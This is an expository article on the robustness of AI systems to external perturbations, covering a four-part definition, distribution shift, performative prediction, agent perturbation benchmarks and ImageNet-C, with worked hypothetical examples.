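# Robustness of AI systems to external perturbations, and its place in responsible AI

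## What does it mean for an AI system to be robust?

The robustness of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the degree to which it keeps working as intended when conditions change. People use AI systems under different conditions from those in which developers built and tested them. For example, a hospital may replace a scanner, fog may settle on a camera lens, or a user may word a request oddly. Such changes, called external perturbations, start outside the system and reach it through its inputs, tools, users or environment.

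A system can do very well in testing and still handle external perturbations badly. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of the word "robustness", Freiesleben and Grote (2023) describe a model that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays. Its good scores depended partly on irrelevant details, such as hooks at the edges of the images, which may be different or absent at another hospital.

Robustness and fairness are two of the usual requirements of responsible AI, the practice of building and using AI ethically and legally. Broadly, a fair system does not harm or disadvantage the people it helps make decisions about, for instance by making more mistakes about one group than another.

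### Training, testing and deployment

Most research on robustness concerns systems that learn from examples. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, use a spam filter to illustrate the basic setup. Developers collect N pairs (X, Y), where X is an email and Y is its label, "spam" or "not spam". They assume that each pair is a random draw from a single probability distribution P, the statistical pattern that governs which emails turn up and how often. A training program then searches a large family of functions for one, f, that assigns labels to emails and agrees well with the examples. That function is the model, and its accuracy is the probability that f(X) = Y for a fresh pair drawn from P.

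Developers can only estimate that probability, and the training examples are a poor basis for the estimate because a flexible enough function will match them partly by accident, a failure known as overfitting. Moving one point in a cloud hardly changes a straight line fitted to it, but may greatly change a fifth-degree polynomial. Deep neural networks (models built from many layers of simple adjustable units) are even more flexible. Grote and colleagues point out that such a network will closely fit pure random noise and then fail on the next batch of it.

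The remedy is to hold some data back. Developers fit models to the training data, compare models and settings on separate validation data, and measure the chosen model's performance on test data not used in either step. The test set gives an unbiased estimate only once, because a developer who picks another model after a disappointing test score is using the test data to select the model.

With that discipline, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, for N test examples, the chance that the measured accuracy misses the true accuracy by δ or more is at most 2e^(−2Nδ²). With 10,000 test emails and δ = 0.02, the bound is about 0.0007. A score from a test set of that size is therefore reliable, but only as a measure of accuracy on P.

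A model's training distribution is the pattern of the data it learned from, and its deployment distribution is the pattern of the data it meets in use. The guarantee assumes that both are P, or more formally that all the data are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). When spammers change their vocabulary, the deployment distribution moves away from P. The guarantee then no longer applies to the old score, and testing on another 10,000 old emails will not restore it.

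### The four parts of the definition

In everyday speech "robust" describes one thing at a time. A person with a good immune system is robust, and so is a coffee machine that seldom breaks down. Freiesleben and Grote think this usage leaves out what anyone would need in order to check the claim, and they put four things in its place. The target is whatever should stay stable. The modifier is whatever changes. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target is robust to a modifier if no change of the modifier within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols:

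for every m in D: d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

Here T is the target, M the modifier, D the domain, m any state of the modifier within that domain, and α the tolerance, which is zero or larger. The distance d measures how far apart two values of the target are.

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. The expression T | do(M = m) means the target as it would be if someone intervened to set the modifier to m. This is different from the target in cases where the modifier already equals m, because other things may differ in those cases too. The definition requires only that the target would stay the same if someone changed the modifier, whether or not anyone does. If no possible change to the modifier could affect the target, the claim of robustness is trivially true. For example, a classifier is robust to the colour of the scanner's casing because the casing has no effect on the image.

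The most common target is the model's performance in use, but Freiesleben and Grote also allow single predictions or their explanations. What counts as good performance has to be specified for each application. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), which reduces the definition to "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", compares a filter that picks safe videos for children with a system that spots shoplifters. The filter should almost never pass a harmful video, even if it blocks many good ones. The shop may prefer to catch nearly every thief and accept false alarms. A disturbance that made both systems more lenient would let more harmful videos through and leave more thieves undetected, and a single accuracy figure could hide either failure.

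### One classifier, four scanners

In a hypothetical example, a hospital trains a classifier to find pneumonia on X-rays from the scanner in its radiology department. The classifier is right 92% of the time on X-rays from that scanner. The hospital then tests it on X-rays from three other scanners.

| Scanner | Accuracy | Drop in points | Within a tolerance of 5? | Within a tolerance of 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
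| Radiology department (original) | 92% | – | – | – |
| Outpatient clinic | 90% | 2 | yes | yes |
| Surgical ward | 89% | 3 | yes | yes |
| Emergency room | 84% | 8 | no | yes |

The target is accuracy, the modifier is the scanner and the domain is the set of all four machines. At a tolerance of 5 points, the classifier is not robust, because the formula requires every scanner in the domain to stay within the limit and the emergency room scanner does not. The same classifier is robust if the tolerance is raised to 8 points, or if it stays at 5 and the emergency room scanner is removed from the domain. Two people may agree about every number in the table and still disagree about whether the classifier is robust, so the word carries no information until the speaker has stated the target, modifier, domain and tolerance.

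The choice of distance matters as well. In the emergency room, accuracy falls by only 8 points, from 92% to 84%, but the error rate doubles from 8% to 16%, so twice as many patients get a wrong answer. If d is the absolute difference in accuracy, a scanner on which the classifier did 6 points better would also break a tolerance of 5, though a hospital has little reason to worry about an improvement. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) restates the definition for engineers so that only a loss of performance counts. Conventions also differ on a drop exactly equal to the tolerance. The formula allows it, but a draft standard on testing neural networks that ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, circulated for comment requires the drop to be below the threshold (ISO/IEC, 2025).

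Then there is the "do". Patients in an emergency room are often sicker than those in a clinic, and staff may have to X-ray them lying down. Some of the 8 points may therefore come from the patients and some from the machine. To find the effect of the scanner alone, the hospital would have to image comparable patients on both machines, or better still the same patients. The ISO/IEC draft describes test data of this kind, pairs of data points that differ only in the feature under study. But a hospital that wants to know how the classifier will do in its emergency room, patients and all, has a different modifier in mind, the whole deployment distribution, and for that purpose 84% is the figure it needs. (If the figure is any good. With 200 test images from the emergency room, sampling error alone is about 5 points either way.)

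Someone applying the formula could choose the domain and the tolerance after seeing the results. Leaving out the emergency room, for example, is cheating if people will use the classifier there, but reasonable otherwise. The ISO/IEC draft therefore requires developers to set the threshold before the assessment and to justify it. How strict it should be depends on how much harm an error would do. Freiesleben and Grote would allow a much smaller drop in performance in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

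Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, study a real project, a driverless regional train whose software must find the track in camera images. They list the conditions the train should withstand, including sensor noise, poor light, bad weather, partly hidden track, and dust or droplets on the lens. Each condition gets its own test set and a minimum score based on how likely the condition is and how much harm it could do. They leave deliberate attacks on the images off the list because the project's risk analysis rated such attacks very unlikely, and stating this reason lets readers dispute it. They concede that nobody can show such a list to be complete, so they add a separate search for conditions it misses.

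### Accuracy, generalisation, uncertainty and reliability

A model can be robust without being accurate, because robustness concerns how much its accuracy changes across conditions. A program that labels patients "ill" or "healthy" by tossing a fair coin is right half the time on every scanner, so its accuracy is perfectly robust, but the program is useless. Freiesleben and Grote accept this consequence and hold that it makes sense to ask about robustness only once a model does well enough under its original conditions. The train project instead guards against the problem by setting a minimum score for each condition, without limiting how far the score can drop.

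Doing well on new data from the same distribution is called i.i.d. generalisation, and an ordinary test set measures it. The classifier's 92% is a result of this kind, and the 84% cannot be inferred from it. Some researchers use "generalisation" for data from other distributions too, and NIST, the US standards agency, treats "robustness" and "generalizability" as two names for one property. Freiesleben and Grote object that this wider sense has no conditions for success, because it doesn't specify which distributions the model should generalise to or how large a loss in performance is acceptable. Their objection is fair, although a definition that specified both would be much like theirs. They also separate robustness from extrapolation, which means prediction outside the range of the training data. Extrapolation presupposes that the relation between inputs and answers stays the same, whereas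 robustness doesn't require this. For example, the relation changed for a model that learned in 2020 to recognise COVID-19 from a dry cough and a lost sense of smell, because those signs were less common in the variants circulating two years later.

Uncertainty estimation attaches a degree of confidence to an output or a score. It weighs situations by how likely they are, whereas robustness requires the system to stay within tolerance in every situation in the domain, however rare. Suppose the emergency room takes only 2% of the images and the clinic and the ward share the rest equally. The expected drop is then about 2.6 points, well within a tolerance of 5, but the classifier is still not robust at that tolerance. The hospital can use the expected drop to forecast the total number of errors, but it is little use for making a promise to patients in the emergency room. Uncertainty estimates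 are most helpful with single cases, because a doctor can give less weight to a prediction that has low confidence.

Reliability is the broadest of these ideas. In ISO/IEC's quality model for AI systems, robustness is one component of reliability. Grote and colleagues count everything that can go wrong in development, deployment and the way people use the output as a threat to reliability. A classifier could score 92% on all four scanners and still be an unreliable aid if doctors overruled it when it was right and trusted it when it was wrong.

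### "Under any circumstances"

The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022), defines robustness much more briefly, as the ability of AI systems to maintain the level of performance their developers intended "under any circumstances" (quoted by Schnitzer and colleagues). ISO/IEC (2021) had used nearly the same words in a technical report on neural networks, with a note that the definition is broad enough to include hardware failure.

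No system can satisfy that wording literally. If the X-ray detector fails, every image comes out blank, and no classifier can tell a sick lung from a healthy one. Even the coin-tossing program stops if the power fails. The problem remains when the hardware works. Freiesleben and Grote cite mathematical results, the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that some deployment distribution always exists on which a model does worse. The phrase about the developers' intentions does not solve this, because it qualifies the level of performance but not the circumstances.

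A more charitable reading takes the sentence as an aim. The ISO/IEC draft of 2025 repeats it as a "general goal" that covers several related properties, then calls for a stated domain of use, stated perturbations and a threshold, all of which the sentence lacks. In one of its examples, a speech recogniser is intended for the German spoken in Germany, including speech with background noise or recorded on a cheap microphone, but not for Austrian German. A test on Austrian speakers can still show a buyer what to expect, without any promise that the system will work for them. The report of 2021 also says that existing methods each assess only part of robustness. NIST uses softer wording from another ISO/IEC document, performance maintained "under a variety of circumstances". Almost any system will meet that definition, because two or three circumstances are enough to count as a variety.

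The standards bodies' own testing documents therefore come close to the four-part definition. The short definition causes problems mainly when it is used alone. Tamponi and colleagues worry about this in European law, which requires high-risk AI systems to be robust without specifying what must stay stable or against what.

### One concept or an umbrella word

Some would say that looking for a definition of "robustness" is a mistake, because the word is a loose label for largely unrelated problems. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022), which summarised 380 papers, found the notion "ill-defined" and used from different viewpoints in different branches of the field. Tamponi and colleagues report that in computer vision alone, the word has meant plain accuracy on unseen images, accuracy in a new domain, tolerance of blur and noise, and resistance to attack. Others use it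 for insensitivity to errors in the model's own internal numbers, rather than to anything in the outside world. Philosophers of science have an older sense, in which a result is robust when many different models agree on it, as climate models do on the role of greenhouse gases.

Freiesleben and Grote name this position and reject it by filling in the four parts for each of the supposedly unrelated problems. In a deliberate attack, the target is performance and the domain is the inputs an adversary has altered. When a hospital changes scanners, the target is still performance and the domain is a set of machines. When a tiny change to an image scrambles the explanation of a diagnosis, the target is the explanation. They attribute this variety to people's purposes. The maker of a driverless car fears attacks, while an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus has little reason to fear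 them but should worry that the forecast will change how people behave.

The reply answers the claim that these problems share no structure, but the structure it identifies is very general. The coffee machine fits it too, with its output as the target and the kitchen as the modifier, yet this gives us no reason to think that coffee machines and X-ray classifiers break for the same reasons. Nor does a shared definition imply a shared remedy. Freiesleben and Grote themselves say that defences against attacks tend to work only for certain attacks and may reduce accuracy on ordinary data, while for a change of scanner they suggest training on X-rays with altered backgrounds. A sceptic can therefore accept the definition and still hold that a good result for one modifier is weak evidence about another, which is the point that matters most in practice. For example, a classifier that passes on all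 four scanners may still fail when someone tampers with a few pixels.

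## What counts as an external perturbation?

A hospital that buys a new scanner and an attacker who alters a few pixels both cause external perturbations, because both change a classifier's input from outside the system. A failing memory chip, a programming error or randomness can also ruin a result, but these are not external perturbations because they start inside the system.

### Inside and outside the system

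Randomness is easy to mistake for the effect of a perturbation, especially in agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools or acting on their surroundings. Most agents run on language models, which can answer the same request differently each time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore measure consistency and robustness separately. For consistency, they repeat each task under identical conditions and compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. For robustness, they divide the agent's accuracy under a disturbance, such as a tool that times out, by its accuracy without the disturbance.

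*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a benchmark for finding faults in agents' logs, runs the same model on the same task with and without a fault, to separate faults in the environment from errors in the model's own reasoning. Pairing runs is a sound idea, but if the agent is erratic, the tester has to repeat both runs many times. Suppose an agent completes a booking in 80% of runs, and the tester introduces a "fault" that has no effect. In 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2), the normal run will succeed and the run with the fault will fail, and the tester will wrongly blame the fault.

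What counts as external also depends on where the system's boundary lies. The same benchmark treats everything around the model as environment, including the tools, the other agents to which the model delegates work, and the guardrails that block forbidden actions. A customer who bought the whole product would call a broken guardrail an internal defect. Third-party tools raise the same difficulty. If an airline's service returns a wrong fare to a travel agent program, the program's developer will call the cause external, but the traveller who pays that fare bought one product and may not care about the distinction.

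Sensors are even harder to classify. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue for assessing AI systems from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) separate the trained model from its "embedding", the hardware and software around it. By this distinction, a car's camera is outside the model but still part of the car. They treat ordinary sensor noise as a matter of robustness, and would rather leave complete sensor failure to conventional safety engineering, which can detect it without AI. But a camera can deteriorate slowly, with no clear point at which noise becomes failure.

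A workable rule is to draw the system's boundary around whatever the people responsible for it can repair. They should fix faults inside the boundary, and the system has to withstand disturbances from outside. They should also set the boundary before testing, because otherwise they can blame any failure on something external.

Some failures occur without any perturbation. Fraunhofer HHI's *Robustness* (2019), a discussion paper on AI in health care, lists two sources of robustness failure: a changed environment and a requirement the developers forgot to state, such as not treating people differently for wearing a hat. In the second case, the conditions may be identical to those of the test, but the developers never measured what went wrong.

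### Where a perturbation enters

External perturbations can reach a system by five routes.

| Point of entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The input signal | Fog settles on a camera lens |
| The population of cases | A clinic starts to see older patients |
| The way the world responds to actions | A wet road lengthens a car's braking distance |
| Tools and data services | A weather service renames a field in its reports |
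| Users and other agents | A user makes a request indirectly |

For systems that act, the most exact version of such a list comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, found that researchers used "distributional shift" for several different things, and they start instead from a single step of interaction. The world is in a state s, the program receives an observation o and takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the program receives a reward r. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

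p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor can change on its own. For a warehouse robot, p(s), which corresponds to the population of cases, describes where the robot starts and how the shelves are arranged at that moment. Fog changes p(o | s), which describes what the robot's camera shows in a given situation. A slippery floor changes p(s′ | s, a) because the same push carries the robot further. The reward factor changes when people change what they want from the robot.

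The remaining factor, p(a | s, o), describes how the robot's hardware turns what the robot has learned into actions. If a company moves the software to cheaper chips that round numbers more coarsely, the robot may act differently in the same situation. Wibowo and colleagues count this as a shift like the others, but by the definition used here it is an internal change, since nothing outside the robot is different.

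The paper defines a shift as a change in the rule that produces the data. Obstacles that move one cell per step change the observations without causing a shift, because the rule stays fixed. A shift occurs if they begin to move two cells per step. A shift can also leave the data looking the same. In one of the paper's examples, an agent starts on the left side with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but someone has mirrored the camera, so the agent still observes "left" with probability 0.7. Two of the five factors have changed, but the agent can't detect this from its observations until it moves and goes the wrong way.

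Wibowo and colleagues tested each kind of change separately in a simple simulated grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and a goal. They trained three standard learning methods, DQN, A2C and PPO, for 250 episodes, then changed one factor and continued training for another 150. Every change left every method with a lower success rate than it had with no change. When the obstacles began to move, DQN recovered almost to its old level, while PPO's success rate fell more than it did under any other change. When the observations shifted by one cell, the success rates of DQN and A2C dropped sharply and PPO's dropped only a little.

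The experiment used a toy world and five runs per condition, so it cannot show which point of entry is the most dangerous in general. There is also no common scale for comparing the size of a moving obstacle with that of a displaced image. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that a method may withstand one kind of change but not another, and the researchers also cite robot benchmarks for this.

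Agents built on language models take in information from more sources than a camera-based system does. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four: the user's request, the procedures the agent must follow, the context carried over from earlier work, and the descriptions of its tools. Information from each source may be missing, redundant or incorrect, which gives twelve kinds of perturbation. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) adds abnormal returned content and abnormal running conditions, which can arise after the agent calls a tool.

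Xu and colleagues also have some evidence that it is useful to sort perturbations by point of entry. Perturbations that entered at the same point tended to harm the same tasks, more so than perturbations that shared only a type, such as "missing". The overlap was partial, and each of the twelve kinds still harmed its own set of tasks.

Other agents fit the scheme least well. If several trading programs learn at once, each faces a market whose responses keep changing as the others learn. The change is external to each program, but if we treat all the programs as one system, it is ordinary learning inside that system.

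### Cause and timing

Perturbations also differ in cause. Freiesleben and Grote distinguish natural changes, such as different lighting in an X-ray room, from adversarial changes, which someone designs to make the system fail, and from changes caused by the system's own predictions. In an adversarial case they cite, noise too faint for a person to see made a classifier confidently label images of moles as malignant.

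The cause of a perturbation may not be visible in the input. *AgentCheck* (2026) sorts tool faults into failures of execution (such as a timeout, an error message, refused access or a renamed field), defective data (such as an outdated value or an empty result) and hostile content (such as hidden instructions or a fabricated fact). An outdated exchange rate and one invented by a fraudster could be the same number, and an agent that sees only the number cannot tell them apart.

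The cause of a perturbation matters a great deal for estimating the risk, though. A weather office can supply the frequency of fog. An attacker looks for the rare input that works and then uses it every time, so its rarity offers no protection. Poretschkin and colleagues add that such inputs matter even where no attacker is likely, because they usually expose a weakness in the model that also matters outside attacks.

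A change may come between training and use, during use, or both. A robot trained on dry floors may be put to work in a wet warehouse, or the floor may get wet while the robot is carrying a box. A change during use poses a particular difficulty because the agent may already have acted on the earlier conditions. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which classifies the failures of agents on long tasks, describes how early assumptions about a screen's layout or a database's structure become outdated before the agent uses them. Small disturbances then compound from step to step.

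A perturbation during use can occur early or late in a task. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), an experiment on agents that use tools, scheduled each fault for a step number no lower than half the number of user turns. In practice, 42.1% of the faults occurred at the first or second step, in tasks whose reference solutions took a median of seven tool calls. An agent that meets a fault this early has little finished work to lose.

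Perturbations also differ in how long they last. *When Tools Fail* (2026) includes faults that affect only the first call to a tool, so trying again works, and faults that last for the whole task, so the agent has to find another way. It also separates explicit errors from wrong outputs in a normal format. A lasting fault with no error message is presumably the hardest combination, since trying again returns another plausible wrong answer.

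### Three kinds of distribution shift

For a model that learns from pairs of inputs x and correct answers y, statisticians classify changes in the data by which part of its distribution is affected. P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each answer is correct, and P(y given x) is the probability of an answer for a given input.

A hypothetical clinic uses a model to estimate a patient's chance of having COVID-19 from one symptom, a lost sense of smell. The training data cover 1,000 patients. Of the 100 with COVID-19, 50 have lost their sense of smell, and so have 18 of the other 900. The model therefore estimates a 74% chance of COVID-19 (50 in 68) for a patient with the symptom. Three things might then happen.

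In a covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y given x) stays the same. The clinic might start inviting people who report a lost sense of smell, until they make up 30% of its patients. In a label shift, P(y) changes, but each condition still looks as it did, so P(x given y) stays the same. The epidemic might recede until only 10 patients in 1,000 have the disease. In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and answers, P(y given x), changes. A new variant might spread that causes loss of smell in only 10 of every 100 cases.

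| Situation | P(x): patients who have lost their smell | P(y): patients with COVID-19 | P(y given x): COVID-19 among those who have lost their smell | P(x given y): lost smell among those with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.8% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Covariate shift | 30% | 26% | 74% | 85% |
| Label shift | 2.5% | 1% | 20% | 50% |
| Concept shift | 2.8% | 10% | 36% | 10% |

P(x) changes in every case, so a clinic that monitored only its inputs would notice the change but couldn't tell what caused it. The receding epidemic and the new variant would look nearly identical, at 2.5% and 2.8%.

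The label shift also lowers P(y given x), from 74% to 20%. Concept shift is often defined simply as a change in P(y given x), which, read literally, would include most label shifts. It is more useful to distinguish the two by what stays fixed, because the remedy depends on it. In the label shift, the disease still looks the same, so the clinic can correct the model with Bayes' rule. The odds of disease among all patients have fallen from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11. Dividing the old odds for a patient with the symptom, 50:18, by 11 gives about 1:4, or 20%. The clinic can't make such a correction for the new variant until it has collected new cases with known diagnoses.

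Freiesleben and Grote classify the change in COVID-19 symptoms after 2020 as label shift. By the definitions above, it is a concept shift, because the relationship between the disease and its symptoms changed.

### Does the correct answer change?

The word "robust" suggests that a stable output is a good output. For a single output, that depends on whether the change leaves the correct answer as it was. If it does, the output should stay the same. If the correct answer has changed, a stable output is the error. (When the target is accuracy, as it was for the four scanners, the conflict disappears, because a system may have to change its outputs to stay accurate.)

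A stop sign with a small sticker on it is still a stop sign, and a car's software should still recognise it, whether someone put the sticker there as a prank or as sabotage. Freiesleben and Grote mention a similar real attack, in which a coloured patch placed in the scene disabled the part of a self-driving system that estimates motion from video. The patch did not change how the other objects were moving, so the correct output was the same as before.

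A stop sign covered in snow is a harder case, because the correct answer hasn't changed but the image may no longer contain enough information to find it. The car might still identify the sign from its shape or from a map. If it can't, it should slow down and treat the junction as unknown. The test therefore needs a second part that checks whether the system can still reach the correct answer with the information it has.

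Xu and colleagues built this situation into some of their tasks. In one, an agent must find the added value of a corporate acquisition, but the researchers have removed a figure it needs. The correct answer is still 5,871.6 million dollars, so the agent must ask for the missing figure before it can calculate the answer.

The number of words changed in a request is a poor guide to whether its meaning has changed. Rabanser and colleagues give "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as two requests that should have the same result, although they share only the word "my". "Pause my subscription" differs from the first by a single word but calls for a different action. An agent that cancelled in all three cases would be very stable, but it would be wrong in the third. Anyone who generates paraphrases automatically for a test therefore has to check that each one keeps the original meaning. For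 a similar check, Xu and colleagues used a second language model to reject edits that changed the goal of the task or made it impossible to complete, though that model can also make mistakes. Some requests cannot be carried out as written. *ToolRobustBench* includes requests that contradict themselves. If someone asks for a morning flight that leaves after 3 p.m., for example, the agent should ask which time they want.

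In the clinic, the correct answer is the best estimate that the symptom supports. After the covariate shift, 74% is still correct for a patient who has lost the sense of smell, so the model's estimate should not change. After the new variant arrives, the correct estimate is 36%, and a model that still outputs 74% is stable but overstates the risk by a factor of about two.

The test is easy to apply to the sticker because anyone can look at the sign. For the new variant, nobody knows the correct answer until laboratory results come back, and by then the model may have misjudged hundreds of patients.

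### Disturbances to handle and inputs to decline

The Fraunhofer catalogue turns a similar distinction into a procedure. It starts with the application domain, the inputs that developers expect in operation and intend the system to process correctly. Within that domain, the model should cope with disturbances such as noise, poor positioning of an object or a change in the weather. The system should detect and intercept inputs outside the domain, for which no meaningful answer is expected.

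Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a voice assistant that is spoken to in a language it was not built for and could mistake the words for a product order. Another example is a drone designed for open country that someone flies between tall buildings. Even a closed setting doesn't fully prevent such cases, because a person may end up on a conveyor belt meant only for machine parts.

They call the dividing line between the two the application boundary. It is the highest level of disturbance at which the model should still get the answer right. Developers should express it as a number where possible, such as the share of a pedestrian's body that is hidden from the camera, or the strength of a voice relative to the background noise. The same kind of disturbance can fall on either side, depending on its severity. The model might be expected to detect a pedestrian half hidden by a parked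 car, while one hidden up to the eyes might be a case for caution.

Fraunhofer HHI draws no such boundary. Under its definition, a robust system must avoid gross errors under slight changes or "at least handle them benignly", for example by alerting a human operator. A driverless train that stopped and called for help whenever there was light fog would meet that definition but be useless in foggy weather. The catalogue's separation is better on this point because it requires developers to commit to the conditions in which the system has to work.

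In the catalogue, the developers decide where the boundary lies. They estimate how often and how severely each disturbance will occur and what damage an error could do, then document and justify the result so that an assessor can examine it. In the driverless train project, Schnitzer and colleagues require a team with expertise in safety, AI and the railway to approve the reasons for excluding deliberate attacks, but they do not list passengers as part of that team.

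Developers have a motive to draw the boundary narrowly, since each hard case they exclude improves their robustness figures. The catalogue weakens this motive because, for each kind of input they exclude, they must either provide a way to detect it and a planned response, or explain why none is needed. A risk analysis can estimate how many partly hidden pedestrians a car will miss, but technical expertise doesn't settle how many misses are acceptable.

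### Predictions that change their own environment

Some systems cause the changes they must then be robust to, which researchers call performative prediction. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a hospital that uses a model's estimates of severe COVID-19 to decide whom to treat first. High-risk patients, or people who distrust algorithms, may start to avoid that hospital, so the model is then used on a different population from the one it was trained on. The perturbation is still external, because it comes from people's choices, but it would not have happened without the model.

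Loan scoring is the standard example. Suppose a bank's model has learned that applicants with a record of many small, punctual payments seldom default. Of 100 such applicants, 5 default. Another 100 people, of whom 15 would default, hear of this and start making small payments purely to raise their scores. The bank now has 200 applicants with the same record, of whom 20 default. The default rate for that record has doubled from 5% to 10%, a concept shift that the model itself caused.

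The test of the correct answer applies here too. Someone who moves small sums around to raise their score is as likely to default as before, so the score should not change. It should rise for someone who pays off a large debt, because they have become a safer borrower. To reward only the second kind of behaviour, the bank has to know which behaviour causes people to repay and which merely accompanies repayment. Freiesleben and Grote point out that this is a difficult problem of causal inference.

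The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new data, but applicants then respond to the retrained model. A simplified calculation shows what can follow. Let w be the weight the model gives to small payments, on a scale where 1 is the weight they would deserve if nobody tried to influence the score. The more weight they carry, the more people imitate them and the less they reveal, so that each round of retraining gives

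new w = 1 − c × old w

where c measures how strongly applicants respond. If c is 0.5, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.75 and 0.625, and settles at two thirds. At that point retraining changes nothing further. If c is 1, the weight jumps between 1 and 0 for ever: the bank trusts the payments, everyone makes them, the bank ignores them, people stop, and the payments become informative again.

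Freiesleben and Grote report that stable states of this kind, in which a model performs well and causes no further shift, exist only under very demanding conditions. In the simplified case, c must stay below 1. Even then, small payments raise a score at the stable point, so people who know the trick keep an advantage over people who don't. The bank can't determine c from its old records, because those applicants had no model to respond to. It has to deploy a model and observe how people respond.

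## How is robustness to ordinary disturbances measured?

To test the robustness of a model that classifies or predicts, the tester runs it on ordinary data, runs it again on disturbed data, and sees how much worse it does. However, two sensible ways of comparing the results can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### A test from start to finish

Suppose a fruit packer wants a camera system that finds bruised apples on a conveyor belt. The first step is to state the operating conditions, which are the circumstances in which the packer will declare the system fit for use. These might be lamps at no less than 60% of full brightness, a belt speed of up to one metre per second, and a lens that staff clean once a day.

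The tester then chooses disturbances that can occur within those conditions, here dim light, dust and motion blur, and several severities of each. The severities are more useful to the packer if they are tied to something measurable in the plant, such as "blur at one metre per second" rather than "blur level 3". Someone should also check that the bruises are still visible in the worst images.

The next step is to test the system on clean and disturbed images, ideally of the same apples, so that only the disturbance differs. Software can add blur or darkness to existing photographs, which is quick and easy to repeat exactly. Dimming the real lamps takes longer, but it avoids relying on a simulation that may be unrealistic.

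Suppose two models produce these error rates:

| Model | Clean | Dim light | Dust | Motion blur | Mean of the three disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 24% | 30% | 66% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 42% | 44% | 42% |

On average, A makes fewer errors under disturbance (40% against 42%), but its error rate has risen by 20 points and B's by only 12. Ben Braiek and Khomh also list the ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use for agents. By that measure, A keeps 75% of its accuracy (60/80) and B keeps 83% (58/70), so B again looks more robust, partly because its accuracy was lower to begin with.

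The error rates matter more to the packer than the losses, because the packer has to deal with the errors. The mean is still a poor guide, because it weights every disturbance equally. If the photographs are clean except when the belt runs at top speed, A makes fewer errors overall as long as less than about 31% of the apples pass at that speed, and B makes fewer if the share is higher. A smaller loss matters more to a researcher testing whether a new training technique makes models less sensitive to disturbance.

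A good report gives the result for each disturbance and severity, along with the mean and a margin of error. If the tester used 1,000 apples, each error rate near 40% is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the 2-point difference between the means could easily be chance. Training usually starts from random numbers, so developers who train the same model several times can also get quite different results on disturbed data.

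### The ImageNet-C benchmark

Testers who each choose their own disturbances can't compare their results. For image recognition, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, offered a standard set. They started from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers had long used to compare models, and wrote programs that damage its test images in 15 ways:

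- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 damaged versions of the test set, known together as ImageNet-C.

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of a reference model, the 2012 network AlexNet. For a corruption c, with E(s, c) as the error rate at severity s, the corruption error is

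CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)]

If a model's five error rates for fog add up to 210 and AlexNet's add up to 350, the model's corruption error for fog is 0.6, which researchers usually write as 60. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the corruption errors for all 15 corruption types. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

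ResNet-50, a widely used later network, had an mCE of 76.7. Its error rate on clean images was 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%, so it made 45% fewer errors on clean images but only about 23% fewer on damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error rate before dividing, so it compares only the accuracy each model lost to the damage. On that measure ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. As with models A and B, the two measures disagree. ResNet-50 made fewer errors on damaged images mainly because it was more accurate on clean ones.

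Some designs did better on corrupted images than their clean accuracy would suggest. DenseNet-121 had a higher error rate on clean images (25.6%) than ResNet-50, but a lower mCE (73.4) and a relative mCE of 92.8. Corruption error also varied widely around the mean, ranging for ResNet-50 from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. (The worst case, in which an opponent picks the disturbance, needs different methods.) But the mean corruption error (mCE) weights all 15 corruptions equally, and nobody has shown that they are equally common, for example that frosted glass occurs as often as JPEG compression. The packer works indoors, where there is no fog, and would do better to use only the dust and blur results.

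The rules discourage training on the 15 corruptions, since that would inflate the score. In earlier experiments, a network trained on one kind of blur did not learn to cope with other kinds. The benchmark includes four extra corruptions, such as mud or rain spattered on the lens, for developers who need damaged images while tuning a model.

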